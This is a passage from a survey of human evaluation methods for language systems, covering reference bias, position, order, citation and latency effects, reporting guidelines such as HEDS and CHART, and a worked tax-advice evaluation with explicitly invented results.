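| A person (the reference) | 2.85 | 2.94 | |

GPT-3's summaries ranked first when raters saw the article and last when they saw the reference summary. Raters who saw the article liked the reference least, so those who saw the reference were marking GPT-3 down for differing from a summary that scored worse than its own.

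The experiment shows that likeness to a reference can be a very poor substitute for quality. It doesn't prove that the raters were biased, because the question changed along with the material, and the people asked to judge likeness to the reference did so.

Taking the reference away caused a different problem. Some raters may have scored how much they liked the summary and paid little attention to the article. Across the 12 systems, the scores from raters who saw the article correlated at 0.926 with the scores from raters who didn't, and at 0.875 with summary length. Liu and colleagues also looked closely at four raters. Each rater's scores with the article correlated more strongly with their own scores without it (0.404) than with other raters' scores with it (0.188).

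Liu and colleagues broke each reference into single facts and asked raters only whether the summary contained each one. They used this method to build RoSE, a collection of about 22,000 judgements on summaries by 28 systems. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was about 0.76, compared with 0.22 when they scored summaries alongside the article and 0.27 alongside the reference. With this method, a summary doesn't lose points for using different words from the reference, but only the facts in the reference count.

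### When the reference is worse than the text

References made more sense when people nearly always wrote better than machines. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined WMT contests in which experts had marked errors in both the human references and the machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the references placed between second and ninth. Depending on the contest, the experts found errors in 19% to 87% of the reference passages.

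A rater who trusts a faulty reference will penalise a correct translation, as happened in Ma and colleagues' Chinese set. Kim and colleagues tested how much damage such faults do by planting errors in references, but only with automatic scores. Replacing the names of people and places changed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems. (Their paper cites Ma and colleagues as further evidence of reference bias, although that study came to the opposite conclusion.)

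Even an error-free reference may settle something the source leaves open. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be either man's. If the reference makes it Mohan's, a translation that keeps the ambiguity will look wrong, even though it is more faithful to the source. Gain and colleagues therefore want the source to be the standard and the reference only an aid.

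They also ran a fixed-text test on COMET, an automatic score that uses the source, the translation and a reference. Pairing a good translation with the wrong reference lowered its score about ten times as much as pairing it with the wrong source. The test would be worth repeating with bilingual people who see both the source and the reference, to find out which they rely on.

Evaluators can also judge a translation without seeing the source or a reference. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four professional translators judge Portuguese translations of travel reviews and help pages without the English originals, and then again with them a week later. When the translators compared two systems, the systems averaged 3.8 and 4.7 out of 5 without the source and 3.8 and 4.6 with it. The researchers judged that 325 of the 333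 errors (98%) could be detected from the Portuguese alone. For example, one system used three different words for the Great Wall of China, including the words for an indoor wall and a garden wall.

The study is too small and too favourable to settle the matter. The translators always worked without the source first, so they could reuse their earlier findings in the second round. They were also experienced enough to guess the English behind an odd phrase, which ordinary readers couldn't do. Six of the eight errors that required the source to detect were major, and checking without the source misses fluent sentences with the wrong meaning.

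The safest remedy, which Fomicheva and Specia recommend, is to show raters the source whenever they can read it. If they can't, researchers can have an expert check several references and then divide the raters among them, so that one translator's choices don't set the standard. Researchers can also include the reference, without a label, among the texts that expert raters judge. If the experts prefer the systems' texts, as the raters did in Liu and colleagues' study, the reference shouldn't be the standard.

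### Left or right

The position of an answer on the screen can also affect votes. Arena's visitors favoured the answer on the left. By contrast, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of paired chatbot answers, reports a 5.1% difference in raters' preferences in favour of the second answer. The cause is unclear because stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

Showing a pair again with the sides swapped tests whether position affects the verdict. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot answers in several languages, did this for 10% of its pairs, and human raters gave the same verdict over 90% of the time on average. Position can therefore explain only a small share of their verdicts, and some of the changes were probably raters changing their minds.

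Random placement is the usual remedy for position bias, but in a small study it can leave the sides uneven. With 20 items, a coin toss will put system A on the left at least 14 times in about 6% of studies. If the left-hand answer wins 55% of votes between equal systems, A can expect 52% of the votes when it is on the left 14 times. Putting A on the left for exactly 10 randomly chosen items avoids this.

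Position affects some automatic judges more than others. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested three models that return a choice or a score instead of written text. When the models compared summaries, one gave the second summary an advantage of 6.1 percentage points, while position had almost no effect on the other two.

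### Texts beside and before

A text can look worse next to a better one. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, which showed several translations on one screen, the same translation appeared with different neighbours on different screens. A stronger neighbour lowered its score by about 0.5 points out of 100. Similar neighbours and the translation's position on the screen had almost no effect.

Half a point is less than most of the gaps between systems in that experiment, but the two best systems were only 0.1 to 0.8 points apart. If the leading one had always appeared beside stronger translations, it could have lost first place. Choosing neighbours at random, as Zouhar and colleagues did, gives every system the same mix of neighbours in the long run.

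The texts a rater has just scored may also affect the next score. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one of the people rating how subjective texts were noticed that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next ones got lower scores than they might have otherwise. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites studies that found similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech.

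Raters also change over a session. Fomicheva and Specia found that scores varied less towards the end, perhaps because tired raters gave everything a similar score. A system whose texts always came last would look more average than it was.

The remedy is a different random order for each rater, which the shop already uses. This keeps the order from favouring any one system, but it doesn't make the individual scores more accurate. Agreement may also fall, because two raters may score the same text differently after reading different texts before it. Letting raters go back and change earlier scores may help. In an earlier study of news translations, Zouhar and colleagues allowed this, and the raters estimated that they had revised about 20% of the passages.

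Even with the order shuffled, the raters in that study sometimes recognised a translation's source because, for example, it never translated foreign names.

### Visible citations

Citations can impress readers who don't check them. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on chatbots that search the web. Users preferred answers with more citations, and citations unrelated to the claim helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported it (0.27 compared with 0.29 in the statistical model). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

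Researchers seem to be harder to impress with citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 votes by 102 researchers on answers to scientific questions. They measured the number of citations and their variety, which is greater when an answer draws evenly on many sources. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in number lowered it by 3.5.

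These results may show that researchers find repeated citations tiresome, not that they dislike well-sourced answers. If the variety of sources stays the same, extra citations mostly repeat sources the answer has already cited. A second, much smaller set of 169 comparisons gave similar results. Those raters also penalised answers in which the citations in the text didn't match the list at the end.

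Neither study held the text fixed, so answers with more citations may also have been better or worse in other ways. Hou and colleagues adjusted for length and for the amount of unique content in each answer, but they couldn't adjust for everything. A proper test would show one group of raters the original answer, a second the same answer without citations, and a third the same answer with irrelevant citations.

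*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested whether LLM judges were swayed by book citations, web references and quotations from famous people added to answers. Agrawal and Mamidi cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which such signs of authority influenced people as well.

Citations are part of the answer, so judging them separately is better than hiding them from every rater. Some raters can open a sample of the sources and check whether they support the claims, while others judge the text without seeing the citations.

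### Response speed

A rater who chats with a live system also notices how long it takes to reply. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use the same chatbot for writing or advice, and delayed the start of every answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness after the 2-second delay and about 6.1 after the longer ones. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds.

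Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. The delay had no significant effect on trust, clarity or the three other qualities. The result for usefulness is weak, because it wouldn't be significant after the usual correction for testing seven qualities. The answers also varied, because people wrote their own prompts and the chatbot answered them live. But the researchers assigned the delays at random, so the answers should have been about equally good on average across delays.

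A slow reply can also be a disadvantage. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that people rated the virtual characters they talked with as less competent when the characters took longer to respond. A long wait may be more awkward in conversation than before a written draft.

If the evaluation is meant to judge only the text, researchers can remove this cue by generating the answers beforehand and showing both at once, as the shop does. A live site can hold back the faster answer until the slower one is ready.

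### Other people's verdicts

A rater who sees a colleague's score may copy it or may search only for what the colleague missed. Riley and colleagues measured the first risk by showing professional translators planted false marks. The typical translator left 9% of them unchanged in one language pair and 14% in the other. The averages were higher because a few translators accepted far more.

Showing raters a colleague's marks can help a team find as many errors as possible, as it did in Riley and colleagues' other tests. But it ruins a study meant to measure how far people agree, because a rater who copies a colleague will agree with that colleague whatever the text is like.

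Most tests of popularity claims and earlier scores have used automatic judges. Agrawal and Mamidi told their three models to judge only the texts. They also told them that 80% of previous readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, and then reversed the figures. When the models had to choose the funnier of two short texts, the reversal changed one model's choice in 40% of pairs. Repeating an identical request changed that model's choice in fewer than 0.1% of pairs, so the claim about readers must have caused nearly all of the switches. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that LLM judges don't score independently when they see earlier scores.

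People may be more or less suggestible than these models. The shop could test this by showing half of its raters a false majority for A and the other half a false majority for B, then explaining the deception afterwards. In an ordinary evaluation, the simplest remedy is to record each rater's own verdict before showing anyone else's. If raters change their minds after discussion, the researchers can keep both verdicts and calculate agreement from the first ones.

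## Guidelines for human evaluation and the evidence for them

Some guidelines cover a study's design, such as hiding the systems' names, randomising the order and recording each rater's verdict before showing them anyone else's. Others cover what researchers should report, such as the raters' instructions, pay and agreement, and a screenshot of what the raters saw. Reporting these details lets readers decide how far to trust the votes, though it doesn't improve them.

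A study can follow every reporting rule and still be badly designed. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025) explains a medical checklist under which researchers must state whether the raters knew which chatbot they were judging. In its invented sample answer, the raters did know, and that answer satisfies the rule. (The paper warns that its samples illustrate reporting, not good methods.)

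### What four guidelines require

In 2019, van der Lee and colleagues published best practices, mostly about study design. They advise researchers to define each quality and score it separately, recruit enough raters and justify the number, vary the order of the texts, and ask several questions about each quality. Five 7-point questions about fluency, for example, give a total from 5 to 35 instead of a single score from 1 to 7, so they can show smaller differences. A follow-up, *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), links the practices to the stages of a study, from planning to release.

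The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a form for recording how a team ran a human evaluation. Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, revised it after using it in the repeated experiments of the ReproNLP series. The form has 62 questions for a study of one quality, and each further quality adds 21. Researchers copy in the exact question the raters answered, link to the screen they saw, and say how they chose the sample size. An older version had a single question about what kind of raters took part, which the new one splits into separate questions about expertise, pay, whether the researchers already knew any of the raters, and whether any researchers were raters themselves.

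Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that a fluent answer may get an undeserved high score for accuracy, because people tend to find a statement truer when it is easy to read. They recommend that raters check facts one by one and use rating scales only for matters of perception, such as readability. Of the 19 medical papers they examined in which people assessed ChatGPT, nine used a rating scale for factual correctness or completeness.

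They also recommend testing whether a text helps people do something. In an older experiment they cite, people preferred a two-level computer menu but worked faster and made fewer mistakes with a one-level menu. Similarly, people may like a chatbot's draft emails even if using them saves no time.

Medicine has a more formal tradition of reporting guidelines. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, present the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), the checklist with the sample answer about blinding. They first reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice and found fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date the researchers questioned the chatbot. Then 531 people rated possible checklist items in two rounds, and a panel of 48 agreed on 12 items with 39 parts. CHART covers studies in which researchers question a chatbot and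 assess its answers, but not randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time.

| | Van der Lee and colleagues | HEDS 3.0 | ConSiDERS | CHART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Design | Reporting | Design | Reporting |
| Blinding | Not in the list of practices | No separate question | Shuffle texts so that raters can't tell which system wrote them | State whether raters were blind |
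| Order of texts | Vary it and report how | No separate question | Shuffle it | No item |
| Sample size | Recruit enough raters and justify the number | Give the numbers and any power analysis | Consider adding raters and texts | Say how the team chose it |
| Preparing raters | Practice with very good and very bad texts | Describe any training | Set a qualification test | Describe the raters' expertise |

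Guidelines cover blinding unevenly. A team could complete the whole HEDS form without saying whether raters knew the systems' names, although it could mention this when describing what raters saw.

### Where the advice conflicts

An attention check is a question with an obvious answer, which researchers include to catch raters who aren't reading. Elangovan and colleagues recommend putting such checks in every batch. Van der Lee and colleagues are more cautious, citing experiments in which removing the people who failed made the sample less representative. The checks also led some people to put in less effort or give answers they thought looked good. One advantage of using a qualification test before the study instead is that researchers reject people before seeing any of their votes, so their decision can't be influenced by which system those people preferred.

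The guidelines also differ on who should judge. Van der Lee and colleagues prefer large groups of ordinary readers and cite advice that most designs need at least 100 participants. For small expert studies, they cite a minimum of three raters on difficult tasks. The explanation of CHART puts more weight on clinical expertise, but warns that specialists may judge by their own habits instead of the agreed standard, and that their verdicts may not apply to patients if patients are the intended users. Much of this conflict disappears once the question is clear, since patients can judge whether advice is easy to follow and doctors whether it is correct. The minimum of three experts is still a weak rule for any study that makes claims about experts in general. In the repeated experiment on scientific definitions, one pair of raters found a large difference between systems that another pair didn't.

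Van der Lee and colleagues cite evidence favouring seven-point rating scales over those with fewer points, but several other studies found rankings more reliable than scales. Van der Lee and colleagues suggest that asking several questions about each quality might make scales as reliable as rankings, but acknowledge that this was untested.

Elangovan and colleagues propose a remedy for raters who change their minds. In a study of recommendation systems, 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. Some designers of these systems collect repeated ratings, discard those that differ too much, and keep the mildest of the rest. This makes sense for recommendations because a mild rating has little influence on what the system suggests. In a comparison of chatbots, however, this method would discard the hardest items and make the remaining differences look smaller. Averaging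 the repeated ratings would be safer, and researchers could report how often people changed their minds.

### Which remedies have been shown to work

Showing that a fault exists is easier than showing that a remedy fixes it. The table gives the evidence for each remedy, including results from earlier sections.

| Fault | Proposed remedy | Main cost | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few votes or raters | Power analysis, then more raters and texts | Pay and time | Follows from the mathematics. Repeated studies with more raters also varied less, but they differed in other ways too. |
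| Vague criteria | Written definitions and a pilot | A trial round | Partly tested. Translators with clearer guidelines, a fuller tutorial and a better-described scale marked more errors. |
| An overall vote hides its reasons | Separate questions about each quality | More time per text | Tested, with mixed results. Scores for different qualities became less alike, but lawyers' overall choices beat a checklist. |
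| Raters miss errors | Experts, second readings or fact-by-fact checks | Expert pay | Tested. Professionals separated translations better, and second readings found more errors. |
| Length sways votes | Statistical correction | Measuring length and layout | Partly tested. The correction changes rankings, but can remove real quality too. |
| Raters know the source | Hidden names | Very little | Tested for human and AI labels. Changing the label on the same text changed votes. |
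| Researchers hope for one result | Double-blinding and a fixed analysis plan | A second person | General grounds, supported by experiments in psychology. |
| Leading questions | Neutral wording | Very little | General grounds. |
| Order or position | Random, balanced order | Very little | Balances the systems by design. |
| A reference sways raters | Show the source, or record a verdict first | Raters who can read the source, or a second round | Disputed for translation. For summaries, changing the material changed the ranking, but the question changed too. |
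| Careless raters | Attention checks | Lost raters | Mixed, because experiments found side effects. |
| Missing details | A standard form | Time for paperwork | Reporting improved after earlier medical guidelines. |

Guidelines that are expensive to follow need stronger evidence. A team loses almost nothing by rewording a leading question, even if the original wording would have had no effect. Hiring professionals instead of ordinary readers can use up most of a budget, so a direct comparison of the two groups is valuable. Freitag and colleagues made one by having both groups score the same translations on the same scale.

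The evidence for hiding names is unusually direct because the studies include a group that sees no labels, and that group's judgments are a blind evaluation. However, most of this evidence comes from comparisons of human and AI writing.

Huo and colleagues support reporting forms by citing evidence that studies reported more after earlier medical guidelines came out. An improvement over time can have other causes, and fuller reporting doesn't make a study's result more accurate. Huo and colleagues say only that they hope CHART will indirectly lead to better methods.

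### A tax-advice study from start to finish

Suppose a consumer organisation wants to answer the question "Is assistant B more accurate than assistant A for tax advice?"

The team first has to define "accurate". It counts an answer as correct if a taxpayer who followed it would pay the right amount on time. An answer that only recommends seeing an accountant counts as incorrect, and the team will report how many of these each assistant gave. The explanation of CHART recommends deciding in advance how to classify such non-committal answers. Clarity and friendliness matter too, but ordinary taxpayers can judge those better than experts, so the team leaves them for another study.

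The team then draws a random sample from the thousands of tax questions that the organisation's members have sent in, keeping the shares of employees, landlords, pensioners and the self-employed the same as in the full set. It removes personal details and puts each question to both assistants on the same day. It starts a new chat for each question so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and saves the full answers, the date and the version of each assistant.

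To choose the sample size, the team decides that a lead of 10 percentage points would be big enough to matter to members. Both assistants answer the same questions, so only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. The number of questions for 80% power is:

n = ((1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)) / g)²

Here g is the lead the team wants to detect, and d is the share of questions that exactly one assistant answers correctly. If B alone is right on 20% of questions and A alone on 10%, then g is 0.10 and d is 0.30. The team needs about 233 questions, which it rounds up to 240. If d were 0.40 and g stayed the same, the team would need about 310.

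The team runs a pilot with two tax advisers and 20 other questions, which is far too few to estimate B's lead but enough to find a gap in the definition. One answer quotes last year's tax-free allowance. One adviser marks it wrong, while the other marks it correct because the taxpayer's bill comes out the same. The team adds a rule that an outdated figure counts as an error only if it changes what the taxpayer should do. Even simple questions can need such rules. Elangovan and colleagues give the example "Is there a dog in this image?", which leaves raters unsure whether the dog has to be a real animal.

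For the main study, the team recruits 12 other advisers who have never worked for either assistant's developer. Each must find at least eight of the ten errors planted in a qualification test. The team pays by the hour so that nobody earns more by rushing.

A colleague replaces the assistants' names with codes, removes greetings and brand names, and puts all the answers into the same plain layout. Using the same layout would be a mistake in a study of readability, but layout doesn't affect whether a tax calculation is correct. Another colleague, who doesn't know the codes, runs the sessions.

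The same two advisers independently judge both assistants' answers to a question, so a strict adviser is strict with both. They see one answer at a time, with the two answers to a question in different sessions. Software randomly decides the order, and each assistant's answer comes first equally often. Something in the first answer may help an adviser spot a mistake in the second, but this affects both assistants equally.

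A tax specialist has written a reference answer to each question, and another has checked it. The advisers first judge the assistants' answers without seeing the references, looking up whatever they would normally consult and recording a verdict on each answer. An adviser sees the references only after judging all 80 of their answers, then goes through the answers again and keeps or changes each verdict. If advisers saw the reference straight after judging the first assistant's answer, they could use it to judge the second assistant's answer to the same question.

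The team keeps both sets of verdicts. It uses the first to measure agreement between advisers and the second for the main result, because most tax questions have a right answer and even advisers miss errors. An adviser can report that a reference is wrong, and a specialist who doesn't know the codes then checks it. If two advisers still disagree about an answer, a third decides.

The team preregisters the study by publishing its analysis plan before the sessions start. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend considering this whenever a study tests a definite hypothesis, because many small choices made after seeing the data can together produce a false result. Stopping early is one such choice. If the team tested for a winner after each fifth of the questions and stopped at the first significant lead, it would name a winner in about 14% of studies of equally accurate assistants, instead of 5%.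 The plan therefore commits the team to all 240 questions. It also names one main comparison. If the team had tested clarity and friendliness as well, a simple way to correct for the three tests would be to divide the 5% threshold by three.

The team attaches a HEDS form to the plan. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that researchers can fill in most of the datasheet before a study begins. Belz and Thomson recommend filling it in once the design is final and updating it only if something unavoidable changes, such as an adviser dropping out.

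Here are the invented results.

| | B correct | B incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 143 | 25 | 168 |
| A incorrect | 45 | 27 | 72 |
| Total | 188 | 52 | 240 |

B answered 78% of the questions correctly and A answered 70%, a difference of about 8 points, with a 95% range from 2 to 15. On 70 questions, only one assistant was right, and it was B on 45 of them. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

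The team then checks whether the result depends on any one adviser by recalculating it 12 times, each time leaving out the questions a different adviser judged. Van der Lee and colleagues suggest a more thorough method, a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much results vary between items and between raters.

The published report gives the result for these versions of the assistants, this tax year and this kind of taxpayer. It includes the instructions, a screenshot, the advisers' pay and qualifications, and every individual verdict. It states how often the advisers agreed at first and how often they changed their minds because of a reference. Since B gave wrong advice on 52 questions, the organisation may decide to recommend neither assistant.

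Most of the cost is the advisers' time. If a first verdict takes ten minutes and a second takes three, the 960 pairs of verdicts take 208 hours, which would cost about €12,500 at €60 an hour. Coding the answers, shuffling them and writing the plan might take a few days, and a team that can't afford 12 advisers can still do all three.

### Do researchers follow the guidelines?

Gehrmann and colleagues observed in 2022 that improved evaluation methods are rarely widely adopted. Organisers and participants in the ReproNLP series have regularly filled in HEDS for both the original studies and the repeats, but those researchers already care about careful reporting. In the wider sample that Mei and colleagues read, the typical paper met only seven of their 20 reporting criteria.

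Conferences have introduced checklists for authors, but Mei and colleagues say that reviewers rarely check whether the answers are accurate or complete. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a form completed for a study of five chatbots, lists the version of Microsoft's Copilot as "not specified", although CHART requires a version. An editor could spot that omission in seconds, but would find it much harder to catch a false statement that the raters were blind.

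Even careful researchers make reporting mistakes. Mei and colleagues offer a sample paragraph about their own study to show that good reporting can be short. The sample paragraph gives their agreement on yes/no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. Either pair of numbers would satisfy a checklist, which only records that the researchers reported agreement. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the two passages or recalculate the figures from the raw data.

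Journals can put more pressure on researchers than a voluntary form can. According to the EQUATOR Network, which lists reporting guidelines for health research, six journals published CHART simultaneously, including *JAMA Network Open* and *BMJ Medicine*. A journal can publish a guideline without requiring its contributors to follow it, and Huo and colleagues call on clinical journals to adopt CHART. They expect the main obstacle to be making the right people aware of it. Because chatbots change quickly, CHART's steering group planned to meet every six months until 2026 to discuss developments that might require changes to the checklist.

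Another objection is the amount of work. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (2022), a paper on an earlier version of HEDS, acknowledges that filling in a detailed form is a substantial burden. The current version has 104 questions for a study of three qualities. Belz and Thomson reply that the form takes less work with practice, and their online tool turns the answers into an appendix. Mei and colleagues accept that a team releasing new models quickly may reasonably put speed first, but want it to disclose what it left out. If such a team tests a new version every week with the same raters and questions, it can load last week's HEDS form and change only the details that differ.

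The third common worry is that one standard can't suit every study. Mei and colleagues agree that different aims call for different designs, and ask researchers to explain their choices instead of copying a fixed procedure. That variety is a good argument against uniform design rules, but a weaker one against reporting rules. CHART's requirement to define a correct answer suits medicine and tax but makes little sense for poetry. Researchers who evaluate poems can still publish the question they asked, who answered it and what those people saw.
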